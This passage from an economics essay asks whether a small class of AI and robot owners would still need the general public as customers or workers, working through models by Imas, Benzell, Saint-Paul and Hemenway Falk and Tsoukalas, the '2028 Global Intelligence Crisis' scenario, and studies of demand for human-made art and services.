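Imas's full model replaces the fish with spending habits. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. Everyone also does some baseline spending that doesn't depend on income. This rises when prices fall, but only up to a limit, because people can use only so many toasters. At first workers receive 60% of all income. An extra dollar of income therefore leads to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 dollars of spending. With baseline spending of 38, output is

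38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then reduces the workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to about 40. An extra dollar of income now leads to only 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 dollars of spending, so output is

40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output has fallen by nearly half, although the economy could produce far more than before. To keep output at 100, baseline spending would have had to double to about 76.

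In this version, money that the owners save disappears from the economy. Imas admits that this is a strong assumption, since savings normally pay for investment and lower interest rates encourage firms to borrow them. His second version therefore includes investment but limits how far interest rates can fall. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. He considers this unrealistic unless many new investment opportunities appear, and without them output falls to about 37.

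The owners in the third column of the table invest 60%, so they would need the investment opportunities that Imas doubts they would have. Binder's calculations offer a possible answer, because an industrial base that doubles every year or two can use nearly everything it makes for its own growth, provided somebody wants a larger industrial base.

Even if output collapsed, the owners might hardly be affected. On the island, each of them eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day before and after the machines arrive. All the missing output is food that the workers used to eat. The result is similar in the full model. Before AI, the owners receive 40% of 100, or 40. Afterwards they receive 95% of 52, or about 50, while the workers' income drops from 60 to less than 3. In the version with investment, the owners' income falls slightly, to 95% of 37, or about 35, but they had been saving most of their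 income anyway. GDP is a poor guide to how anyone is doing in this model, and Imas himself warns against using it that way.

He doesn't expect output to shrink in any case. He thinks automation would probably be more gradual and governments would act before things got that bad. He also doubts that the rich would ever have enough, since people keep finding new things to want, from air conditioning to cosmetic surgery, and AI might add treatments that extend life. He does, however, give artificial light as an example of satiation. Its price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody used 40,000 times as much. One of his readers replied that use per person had risen about 13,000-fold, which, if correct, suggests that demand for light was far from satiated.

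The article also discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy needs the public's savings rather than its spending. Young people save part of their wages for old age, and these savings pay for the country's buildings and machines. As software accumulates, firms need fewer programmers to write more of it, so wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, because the stock of physical capital has shrunk by 65%. The loss disappears if people save a much larger share of their income. Owners who invest out of their own profits don't need the savings of the young, so in this model they have no reason to keep the public in work. The model also assumes that the people who receive the income save too little of it, whereas in the island story they save too much.

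### Stagnation or an arms race

Gordon Worley's *The Autofac Era* (2025) predicts that, if nobody builds AGI within about five years, machines will do much of the work while humans continue to drive the economy as consumers. In the comments, cousin_it objected that an economy could run on the desire to expand. Companies with money, power and AI would compete for control, and they would rather spend spare resources on that contest than on feeding people who produced little. Worley replied that the few people at the top would soon be as comfortable as they could be, after which growth would either stop or depend on bubbles that would burst. cousin_it answered that control, expansion and arms races were enough to keep an economy growing.

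Worley may well be right that growth would stop, but the owners could live with that. If the owners of the same small economy wanted only luxuries worth 20 a year, they would need about 86 worth of machines, instead of 300, to supply them for ever. Output would be about 29, of which 9 would replace worn-out machines and 20 would go to the owners. The economy would never grow and would be less than a third of its old size, but its owners would have everything they wanted. Economists usually regard stagnation as a failure because it leaves people poor or out of work, but in this economy the people out of work would not make the decisions.

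His point about bubbles is stronger. If each owner builds factories only because he expects to sell their output to other owners who are also building factories, the boom depends on confidence, as in Kalecki's example. It could collapse once a few owners decide they have enough. The collapse would matter to an owner who had borrowed heavily or who measured his success by his share price. He would still have his house and robots unless his creditors took them.

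The arms race avoids this weakness, because an owner who fears his neighbour's robots has a reason to build more of his own whether or not he can sell anything. Kalecki thought that weapons spending already supported demand in a similar way in the American economy of the 1960s. When the government paid for arms by borrowing or by taxing profits, it bought goods that might otherwise have gone unsold. When it taxed workers instead, they consumed less and total demand didn't rise. With no workers left to tax, every weapon the owners ordered would add to demand unless they cut another purchase to pay for it.

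But an arms race can end if one side wins or the sides sign a treaty. The surviving owners would then return to the small, stationary economy, which does not need mass customers. cousin_it also assumes that the contest is so close that no owner can spare any resources. An owner far ahead of his rivals could feed a great many people without risking his position, and whether he did would depend more on his character than on economics. But if the race continued, it would increase the owners' demand for land and energy that other people were already using.

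In the same discussion, Worley suggested that the rich might hand out a UBI in return for fealty and compete to have the most vassals. Another commenter thought the rich might ask for votes. In either case, non-owners would again have something to offer, but it would be loyalty or obedience, and shopping would only be how they spent the reward.

### What the rich and the data centres buy today

Two figures from 2025 suggest that the American economy had already become less dependent on the average shopper. The research firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of earners accounted for about 49% of consumer spending in the second quarter. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, though it made up only about 4% of GDP.

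The first figure shows that a minority can support a large part of the consumer economy, but not that 10,000 households could. A tenth of American households is about 13 million, and many of them are non-owners who live on the salaries of doctors, managers and software engineers. AI might take those jobs. If so, the concentration of spending is as much a reason to worry about consumer demand as to feel reassured about it.

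Furman's figure shows that building machines can keep an economy growing for a while when other spending is weak, much as Tugan-Baranovsky said. But it is a share of growth, and most of the economy wasn't growing much at the time. It also includes imported equipment, which adds to investment but not to American output. Most importantly, companies built the data centres because they expected to sell AI services to businesses and the public, so their spending can't show what investors would do if they expected no such sales.

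Reich mentions a much larger sum, about $3.2 trillion in AI deals in the first half of 2026. But that total includes takeovers, which may only change who owns a company and not lead to any orders for new machines.

### Firms and lenders that fail on the way

The small economy gets from the first column of the table to the third without difficulty, but a real economy would have to pass through the second, and people would have to pay their debts while it did. The bakers and bus companies, having lost all their sales, would default on their loans, even though the machine makers' profits had risen by as much as theirs had fallen. The banks that made those loans may also have lent to the machine makers, and might then want that money back too.

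*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a long essay from February 2026, imagines a collapse of this kind. Brady (2026) reports in *Fortune* that it was written by James Van Geelen, the founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the story, companies begin to replace office workers in early 2026. At first shareholders gain, because wage bills shrink and profit margins widen. But people who have lost their jobs, or expect to, spend less. Companies with falling sales then try to save money by replacing more workers with AI. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the main US share index, the S&P 500, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The losses spread to private lenders and insurers, and then to mortgages that had looked safe when the borrowers had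 well-paid jobs.

Each company in the story gains by laying off workers, because it saves their full wages while the lost spending is spread over thousands of other businesses. So Reich's appeal to the leaders of AI companies might fail even while they still needed the public. A chief executive could agree that mass lay-offs would hurt everyone's sales and still lay off his own staff, because keeping them would do almost nothing for his company's sales.

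Share prices fell in the week after the essay appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said this might be the first dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded with a report that used current economic data to dispute the whole story, according to Fortune (2026). Data from early 2026 could show that the collapse hadn't started, but not what would happen once AI was as capable as the story assumes.

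Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted the essay's assumptions about AI for the sake of argument but criticised its economics. When an AI agent finds a company's customers a better deal, he pointed out, the company loses revenue but the customers can spend what they save on something else. AI would also cost far less than the workers it replaced. A firm might pay $70 for AI to do $100 worth of human work for a month or two, but soon it would pay $7, and then 70 cents. Competition would bring prices down, so someone on a lower wage might still be able to buy more than before. And because the economy would be producing more, the government could print money and hand it out without causing the inflation that followed the Covid payments.

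Most of this is convincing for the scenario as written, in which roughly nine out of ten people in the labour force still have jobs. Lower prices help anyone with some income, but not a person who has none. Falling prices also make old debts harder to repay, because a borrower whose pay has dropped by a third still owes the same number of dollars on his house. Mowshowitz answered that a lender loses money only if the borrower can't pay and the house is worth less than the loan, and that the safest mortgages are a long way from that point. The government could also create enough money to stop prices from falling. He was confident that voters who were still in charge would get their cheques, but this was a claim about political power, not about whether the owners would need the voters' custom. One of his readers doubted that even a willing government could raise the money from taxes, because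 AI companies can move their profits abroad more easily than workers can move their wages.

The change could also happen without a general crash. Mao's *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* describes a sequence that begins with lay-offs and small-business bankruptcies, while new companies turn to supplying AI firms instead of people. Central banks cut interest rates and governments hand out money, but consumer markets barely keep up while the AI economy grows faster, until its companies trade mainly with one another. During those years the future owners would still need the public, because the firms buying their AI would be selling to people with wages. An owner whose mines, chip plants and power stations already supplied one another could survive a collapse in consumer spending, but an AI company that depended on subscriptions and borrowed money could not, and its creditors might end up owning the machines.

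## Businesses that depend on mass markets

A soap company has more to fear from the loss of consumers than a copper mine does, because robots don't use soap. If its owner has any say in government, he may want the public to have an income so that it can keep buying soap. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), Gilles Saint-Paul of the Paris School of Economics builds an economic model of this idea. He gives all the political power to a few owners, whom he calls oligarchs, and asks when they would gain by keeping the public prosperous.

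### Soap, dishwashers and motorbikes

In the model, everybody buys goods in the same order, from necessities to less urgent things, taking one of each until the money runs out. Saint-Paul numbers the goods along a line that starts at 0, and an income of 1 pays for goods 0 to 1. Suppose soap is good 0.5, dishwashers are good 1.2 and motorbikes are good 1.5. Someone with an income of 1 then has soap but no dishwasher or motorbike.

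Each good can come from a workshop or a modern factory. Anyone may open a workshop, which uses ordinary labour and has a unit cost of 1. The factory's unit cost is 0.5, but a single oligarch owns the technology, and he has to employ a fixed staff of managers and engineers however little he sells. He charges 1, because at any higher price the workshops would undercut him. He therefore earns 0.5 on each unit before paying the fixed staff, and if too few people buy his product, the factory isn't worth running.

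The managers and engineers are also the middle class. Ordinary labour earns a wage of 1, and their higher salaries pay for the goods that this wage can't buy, which makes it worthwhile to mass-produce dishwashers. When AI takes over their work, every factory saves the cost of its fixed staff, but everyone outside the oligarchy now lives on a wage of 1. The soap maker keeps its customers and benefits from the lower costs, while the dishwasher maker has no one left to sell to.

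Suppose the government now taxes profits at 50% and pays out the money as a UBI. The makers of goods 0 to 1 earn 0.5 between them, so the first payment comes to 0.25. People spend it on goods 1 to 1.25. The makers of those goods earn profits in turn, and half of these profits pay for another 0.06 of UBI. The rounds become smaller and smaller and add up to 0.33. Saint-Paul's formula gives the last good that people can afford directly:

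n = l / ((1 − t)p + tc)

where l is income from labour, t the tax rate, p the price and c the factory's unit cost. Without a tax, n is 1. With a 50% tax it is 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.33, which matches an income of 1 plus a UBI of 0.33.

With the UBI, everyone can afford a dishwasher, and the dishwasher maker's profit rises from zero to 0.5 before tax, or 0.25 after tax. The soap maker sells as much as he did without the UBI, so the tax cuts his profit from 0.5 to 0.25.

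### Which owners would pay for a middle class

The oligarchs could also keep their middle-class customers by blocking AI, so that factories would still have to employ managers and engineers. Saint-Paul calls this post-Fordism and compares it to Henry Ford's policy of paying higher wages. The first column of the table shows a case that fits the simpler version of his model, in which people are either skilled or unskilled. Here 60% of people are skilled and earn 1.5 each, just enough for a motorbike, and every factory spends 0.2 on its fixed staff.

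| Profit after tax | AI blocked | AI without a tax | AI with a 50% tax and UBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap (good 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dishwashers (good 1.2) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Motorbikes (good 1.5) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| All owners together | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The three owners want different policies, so the outcome depends on how they decide. Saint-Paul first supposes that one oligarch's preference prevails, much as the median voter's does in some theories of elections. If the soap maker decides, there is AI and no UBI. The dishwasher maker would choose AI with a tax of one-third, the lowest that lets everyone afford a dishwasher, and would keep a profit of 0.33. The motorbike maker would choose AI with a tax of two-thirds, which funds a UBI large enough for everyone to buy a motorbike and leaves him a profit of 0.17. He would earn only 0.10 if AI were blocked, because only 60%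 of people could then buy one.

He would block AI if the government couldn't collect that much tax. If it can collect at most 50%, the public can't afford motorbikes even at the highest possible UBI, and he is better off with a middle class that earns its money in offices. Saint-Paul adds that a ban on AI may be harder to evade than a profit tax, because an oligarch can hide profits from the tax office but has to pay engineers if production requires them.

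The outcome is different if the oligarchs bid for the policy they want. In Saint-Paul's account of lobbying, each one offers a politician money for a particular decision, and the politician makes the decision with the highest total offer. Suppose AI is in use and the oligarchs are bidding over whether to abolish the 50% tax. The makers of goods 0 to 1 would gain 0.25 each, or 0.25 in total. The makers of goods 1 to 1.33 would lose 0.25 each, but there are only a third as many of them, so they can offer at most about 0.08. The politician therefore abolishes the tax, and the dishwasher maker goes out of business.

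The same thing happens whatever the tax rate. In *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy*, the slides of an earlier talk, Saint-Paul (2024) explains that a dollar given to the public can't bring in more than a dollar of extra profit. In the example it brings in only 50 cents, because the UBI of 0.33 raises sales by 0.33 but half of that goes on the cost of making the goods.

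Lobbying can still save the middle class if it blocks AI. If popular pressure makes some redistribution inevitable once AI arrives, the soap maker may prefer to block it, because he earns 0.30 without AI and 0.25 with AI and the 50% tax. In this example, owners as a whole are better off blocking AI if they expect a tax above about 46%. The dishwasher maker, who would gain from the UBI, then favors AI.

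Owners may care about staying in business as well as about profits. If each valued staying in business at more than 0.3, in the same units as profit, the owners as a group would rather block AI than allow it without a tax, because blocking it would let more of their companies survive. Under certain conditions, Saint-Paul proves a similar result for a version of the model with many skill levels.

Reich hopes that business leaders will see how much they need customers. Some do need customers and already understand this, but his hope fails here because the leaders who need the public least have the most money to spend on lobbying.

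### Firms that lay off their own customers

Even owners who need customers may lay them off, as companies do in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quantifies this problem with an example in which seven similar firms share a market. When AI replaces a worker who earns $100, her employer saves $70, before the cost of integrating AI into the business. She recovers 30% of her lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Her employer loses only a seventh of that, or $5.

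Each firm therefore replaces 65% of its workers, although all seven would earn the most if each stopped at 35%. By automating beyond that point, they lose about three-quarters of the extra profit that automation could have brought them. An agreement to stop at 35% would be hard to keep, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. A UBI paid equally to everyone wouldn't slow the lay-offs either, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm keeps its staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, which would charge the firm for the sales its rivals lose as a result.

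Fewer owners would help in this model, because a monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss himself and would stop at 35%. Extreme concentration of ownership therefore looks better here than in dr_s's scenario, but only while the monopolist gets his income from selling to workers.

The model also assumes that owners buy none of their own industry's products. In this example, the problem would disappear if they spent half of their profits on those products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend enough in practice, and they are surely right about products such as soap. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a related model of firms in one local economy, spending by owners changes the size of the effect but doesn't remove it as long as workers spend at least as large a share of their income locally as owners do. The effect can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other jobs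 nearby, but workers who move away take their spending with them.

### If labour is worth nothing

In Saint-Paul's model, AI replaces managers and engineers but not ordinary workers, who still earn a wage of 1. Without a UBI, the factories that make goods 0 to 1 use only half of this labour, so the other half must go into what the oligarchs buy. Saint-Paul ignores the oligarchs' purchases when working out which goods factories will make, because the oligarchs are so few and spread their spending over so many goods. No single luxury has enough buyers to justify a factory, so workshops make luxuries by the old methods. With a 50% tax and a UBI, two-thirds of the labour goes into goods for the public and one-third into goods for the oligarchs.

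The public is thus useful to these oligarchs both as customers and as the workers who make their luxuries. The model can't test the claim that oligarchs need only energy and materials, because one of its assumptions is that they need workers.

If income from labour falls to zero, the formula gives n = 0 at any tax rate. People can't even buy soap, so the factories make no profits from them and there is nothing to tax. This result holds only because everything in the model takes human labour to make. If labour disappears and no machines replace it, the oligarchs have nothing either.

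If robots also do the ordinary work and the oligarchs own them, the public has nothing to spend except its UBI. When the public spends it, the oligarchs as a group would get their money back but lose the goods, as in dr_s's example of the $100 tax.

The owners would still disagree, though over different things. When people had wages, the soap maker could sell to all of them without a UBI. Now he sells nothing unless the UBI reaches 0.5, so he has as much reason to want one as the dishwasher maker had before. His opponents are owners who sell power stations, robots or yachts to other owners, because they would pay part of the tax and get none of the spending back. With enough political influence he might win at their expense, but on Saint-Paul's account of lobbying he would lose.

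An owner of general-purpose robots also has an option that Saint-Paul's oligarchs lack. Each oligarch knows how to make only one good, so a dishwasher maker without customers can only close down. The robot owner could switch his robots to building luxuries or more robots, as the owners did in the earlier example of the small economy without wages. He would lose whatever has no other use, such as a trusted brand, a chain of shops or machinery that only makes soap. If all his wealth were in such things, he could stop being an owner. If he also had land, energy and enough robots, he could use what they produced himself and wouldn't need to make a profit.

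The model therefore applies more to the years before full automation than to the years after. Some powerful people would then have good financial reasons to support the public's income, while others would have good reasons to oppose them. The supporters would be strongest while people still had wages to spend, and they would have to get their policy adopted before their companies failed or turned to other customers.

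### Sharing the cost of a new drug

The oligarchs in Saint-Paul's model profit from selling to the public, but they don't benefit as buyers when the public buys the same goods. The price of each good stays at its old production cost of 1 even when a factory makes it for 0.5, so an oligarch pays as much for mass-produced soap as he would for handmade soap. In practice, the rich gain a great deal from buying the same things as everyone else. Drugs, chips and software are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and millions of other buyers help pay for the development.

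Suppose a drug takes $2 billion to develop. With ten million patients, the development cost comes to $200 each. In a population of 10,000 households, perhaps ten people would have the disease, and they would have to pay $200 million each. A billionaire could afford that to save his life, but not for every illness he might get.

AI itself is expensive enough to raise the same problem. The economist Dean Baker, who doubts that AI companies can earn back their costs, estimates in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up* (2026) that the largest companies would need at least $1 trillion a year to break even, and more likely about $1.5 trillion. If the roughly 130 million households in the United States shared the lower figure equally, each would pay about $7,700 a year. If 10,000 owners shared it, each would pay $100 million a year. That overstates what the owners would lose, because part of the trillion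 covers running computers for other customers and much the same research at rival companies. But even a tenth of it would be $10 million a year for each owner.

Baker argues that the public may not pay for frontier AI, because most people can manage with cheap models. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text. At 50 cents per million tokens, $1 trillion would buy enough output for 150 trillion 20-page papers. If he is right, owners who want the best systems may have to pay for much of the research themselves, even while the public still has money.

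Sharing costs with the public doesn't help the owners if the public's only income comes from them. If the owners pay the tax for a UBI and ten million patients each spend $300 of it on the new drug, the $3 billion covers the $2 billion of development and the $1 billion of manufacturing, but all of it came from the owners. They would have been $1 billion better off paying for the research directly and making only the few courses they needed. The public lowers the owners' costs only while it contributes something of its own, such as work or land. The owners therefore benefit from sharing costs today, but that benefit would shrink as machines replaced people.

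A smaller consumer market could also discourage invention. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, warns that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and that the shrinking consumer market might then offer too little return on AI innovation. This matters less to an owner who orders research for his own use than to a company that develops products to sell, and companies that sold better mining robots to other owners would still have customers.

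Cheap AI research would make such orders easier to afford. If AI cut the drug's development cost by 99%, the ten patients in the 10,000 households would pay $2 million each instead of $200 million. Saint-Paul also assumes that AI replaces the fixed staff, which removes nearly all of the fixed costs in his model. Software would probably become cheapest, because writing it is almost entirely mental work. The cost of a new drug might fall less, since someone still has to make it, test it and wait to see whether it works. Owners could also go on using programs and drug formulas that already exist.

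Chips would benefit least from AI. AI might design one for very little, but a chip plant can't shrink to suit a few buyers, so the owners would have much spare capacity. They could sell the public chips for little more than the cost of materials and energy, but they would not need to.

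## What the owners might want that only other people can supply

People with no money can still sing, nurse the sick, cook dinner or admire a yacht. If the owners want human beings to do these things, premise 3 is false, and some non-owners can make a living by doing them. But there are several kinds of luxury, and many would provide nobody with paid work once machines did the work, so the common answer that the rich will always want luxuries is not enough to refute the whole argument.

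### Four kinds of luxury

Economists call something a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Travel is a luxury for a family that spends $500 a year on it when earning $50,000 and $20,000 when earning $500,000, because the share rises from 1% to 4%. This definition doesn't depend on who does the work. If robots flew the plane and cleaned the hotel, travel could still take 4% of the family's income without employing anyone.

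Some luxuries are expensive because they include something scarce, such as gold or a stretch of coast. Others are positional goods, which people buy for the rank they confer. Relational goods are valued partly because a particular human, or any human, provides them. A purchase can belong to several of these groups, as the table shows. The last column assumes that machines do all the work except what the buyer specifically wants a person to do.

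| | Share of spending rises with income | Scarce material or land | Positional | Relational | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold watch | Usually | Yes | Often | Only if the buyer wants a human watchmaker | The owner of the gold, and perhaps a watchmaker |
| Beachfront plot | Usually | Yes | Often | No | The previous landowner |
| Original painting by a dead artist | Usually | There is only one | Often | Yes | The previous owner |
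| Live concert | Usually | No | The best seats | Yes | The musicians |
| Human nurse | Not necessarily | No | Rarely | Partly | The nurse |

Buying a relational good, one valued for its connection to a particular person, doesn't always provide income to that person. Someone who buys a painting by a dead artist wants the canvas that the artist touched, which no machine can supply, but the money goes to the collector who sells it. A living painter would be paid for a commissioned portrait.

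The nurse is harder to classify, because her patient wants to get well and may also want somebody kind at his bedside. If a machine becomes better at the medicine, he will pay her only for her company. His need for nursing also doesn't grow in proportion to his wealth.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, lists many scarce things the rich could spend their money on without employing anyone, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

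### Why spending might shift towards people

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to work that people value because a person does it. He calls this the relational sector, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he defined it as the goods and services for which having a human in the loop is part of the value.

Suppose a household spends $60 a week on manufactured goods and $40 on services from people, and AI then cuts the price of the goods by 90%. The household can now buy twice as many goods as before for $12, which leaves $88 for services. If the supply of those services can't grow much, their price rises, and so does the pay of the people who provide them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which work that doesn't become more productive gets more expensive relative to everything else. People usually complain about it because it raises the cost of schools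 and hospitals, but Imas welcomes it here because the extra cost goes to workers as wages.

He expects nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs, tailors and live performers to keep their jobs. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He doesn't claim that workers' share of total income will rise, and he accepts that a large part of that income may go to land, energy and computing power. If he is right about demand, the rich would also take longer to reach the satiation that shrinks the economy in his earlier model, because an owner with enough fish could keep hiring people.

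The essay, which MIT FutureTech posted in April 2026, opens with Starbucks. The company had automated more and more of its coffee-making, then decided that this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. Starbucks is a good example of a firm that could have used more machines but chose people, though two of the three improvements he mentioned, the ceramic cups and the seats, are physical goods rather than human service.

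The example also assumes that the household still has its $100 a week. If AI has taken its members' jobs, cheap goods won't help them hire a tailor. The 50 million jobs depend mostly on customers who earn wages, and ten thousand owners have too few children to employ many teachers. What the owners themselves would spend on other people matters much more for premise 3.

### How the rich spend their money now

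Richer people buy things that take more human work. The best data on this are in Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which traces American households' spending back through the whole supply chain and adds up the part that becomes wages. In the 2018 draft, which covers 91,894 households between 1980 and 2015, about 6 to 8 cents more of each dollar becomes wages when the spender is at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

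According to Hubmer, rising incomes kept the share of American income that went to workers stable until about 1980 by shifting demand towards labour-intensive goods. The share then fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer attributes the fall to machines becoming cheaper so quickly that firms' switch from workers to equipment outweighed the shift in demand.

His figures also don't separate work that customers want a human to do from work that nobody has yet automated. A hotel guest pays for cleaners and bookkeepers he never meets, and he might not notice if robots replaced them. The same problem affects Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), whom Imas cites on the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They use household data from the United States and India and figures for 39 countries, and Imas reports that rising incomes explain most of the shift.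 But services include freight and insurance, which few people buy because a human provides them.

*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* comes closer to the owners' case because it considers inequality as well as growth. It estimates that changes in household incomes explain 42% of the rise in the relative wages of high-skilled workers between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the rise for low-skilled workers. The second figure exceeds 100% because other forces held low-skilled wages back. Rising income inequality accounted for about a quarter of the effect. So when the rich get richer, they can create work for cleaners and waiters, at least while no machine does the job as well.

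Imas also points to billionaires, who can already buy any machine-made product and still pay for handmade clothes, art by particular artists and food picked and cooked by hand. This is better evidence of a real preference, but we can't infer from it how many people would be employed to satisfy that preference.

### What buyers pay for a human label

Experiments can separate the effect of a human label from the quality of the product. Columbia Business School describes one set that used 28 images, 14 generated by AI in the styles of artists including Gauguin and Warhol and 14 less famous pictures by the artists themselves. People generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could. Yet in one exercise they valued the art with an AI label 62% less. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the study behind that account, reports six experiments with 2,965 people and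 finds that the bias against AI persisted even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether such opinions affect what people pay. They had 654 participants read part of a short story by OpenAI's GPT-4 and rate it. Participants could then give up some of their payment for the study to read the rest. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that those who knew AI had written the story found it less authentic and less evocative. They gave up just as much money for the ending as the others did, although 40% of participants had said they would pay less for AI-written work. The design makes it hard for a human label to affect payment, because someone halfway through a story may want to know how it ends whoever wrote it.

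Results from markets and auctions are not encouraging for artists either. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that AI images increased sales on a popular image platform and displaced human creators. In *The Creativity of AI*, people bid more for AI-generated watercolour landscapes than for those the researchers had commissioned from artists.

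The taste for human work could also change. A researcher writing in Scientific American ran three experiments with 100 participants each and concluded that people have no instinctive moral objection to AI art but learn one over time. The objection may grow stronger as AI art spreads, or people who grow up with AI art may never learn to object.

These experiments may understate the demand for personal services, because buyers can enjoy pictures and stories without meeting whoever made them. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* observes that workout videos haven't put yoga teachers out of business, whereas nobody buys socks because they feel deeply connected to the person who made them. But yoga teachers have to be in the room with their customers, and a garment worker in a poor country who lost her job to a robot would live too far from its owner to provide that kind of service.

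### New goods and better machines

Trammell starts with the best case for human work. He describes a person's satisfaction with the formula

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so this person has a very mild taste for human work. Suppose L stays at 1. When K is 2, human work takes 12% of spending. When K is 5 it takes 52%, and when K is 10 it takes 99%. With a warehouse full of everything machines can make, this person would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse.

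The result depends on the machines making more of the same goods for ever. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. He therefore replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a limit N that inventions can raise:

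u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If N and K stay equal as they grow, the share of spending on human work is 1/(1 + K), which is 9% when K is 10 and 1% when K is 100. The share falls even though the person's taste for human work hasn't changed, because inventors keep finding other things worth buying.

Trammell gives the example of Coca-Cola, which only one company can make. The original drink had over 50% of the American soda market in 1940 and has under 20% today, because rivals invented many new drinks. He expects a human maker's identity to protect a product about as much as a famous brand does.

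Imas replied that singers are the wrong test, since nursing, teaching and hospitality are far larger fields. He also argued that medieval buyers had no cheap machine-made alternatives, whereas today's rich do and still choose human service. This is a fair point about tailors and chefs, for whom there are good substitutes. It is weaker for nurses and teachers, because the rich developed their preference for humans in those jobs without ever having the choice of a better machine.

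Chess is one of the few cases where machines have long been better than people. Trammell grants that people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs, and he doubts that we will ever pay more for robot football than for the human game. So people can still prefer a human to a much better machine, though in chess and football a few stars can entertain millions.

Machines might also imitate human service closely enough to satisfy most customers. A robot indistinguishable from a human waiter would satisfy a diner who only wanted to feel looked after. A diner who wanted a real person would need proof, which is a problem for a restaurant chain but not for an owner with a cook in his own kitchen. Imitation therefore threatens jobs in the mass market more than the few jobs in the owners' households.

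Time is a more serious limit for the owners, because they can't buy more hours in the day. Trammell points out that most entertainment takes time as well as money, and that someone who prefers driverless cars wouldn't take a human-driven one even if it were free. As machine-made pleasures improve, spending an hour with a human performer means giving up an hour of something better.

### A thousand attendants each

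Suppose each of the 10,000 owners wants 1,000 human attendants, including cooks, nurses, musicians, tutors and gardeners. The owners would together employ 10 million people, or about 0.3% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. To employ all of those workers, each owner would have to hire 360,000.

Even with only 1,000 attendants, an owner who is awake for 16 hours (960 minutes) a day would have less than a minute a day for each. Most of them would have to work where he never sees them, and he has little reason to prefer people to machines for work he doesn't see.

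An owner who insists on a human musician can't use compute instead, so the musician's pay isn't subject to the limit that Restrepo found for replaceable work. It is limited by the number of other applicants. If everyone else is out of work, there are 360 people for each post, and an owner who wants a human nurse but doesn't mind which one can offer very little. A singer the owner particularly admires could ask for far more. In Trammell's formula, human work keeps its value because there is at most one worker per person, but here there are 360,000 workers for every buyer. If one unit of L is a full-time worker, the next worker is worth 0.37 after an owner has hired one, and only 0.00005 after the owner has hired ten.

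The attendants could spend their wages on paying other people for work, and those people could do the same. Suppose everyone earns the same, and a share h of each wage becomes wages for other non-owners. The total number of jobs is then 10 million / (1 − h).

| Share of each wage that pays other non-owners | Total jobs | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 0.3% |
| 50% | 20 million | 0.6% |
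| 90% | 100 million | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1 billion | 28% |

Employing all 3.6 billion would take a share of about 99.7%. Unequal pay would also create more jobs. If attendants earned ten times as much as everyone else and half of each wage went to other non-owners, there would be 110 million jobs, though 100 million of them would pay a tenth of an attendant's wage.

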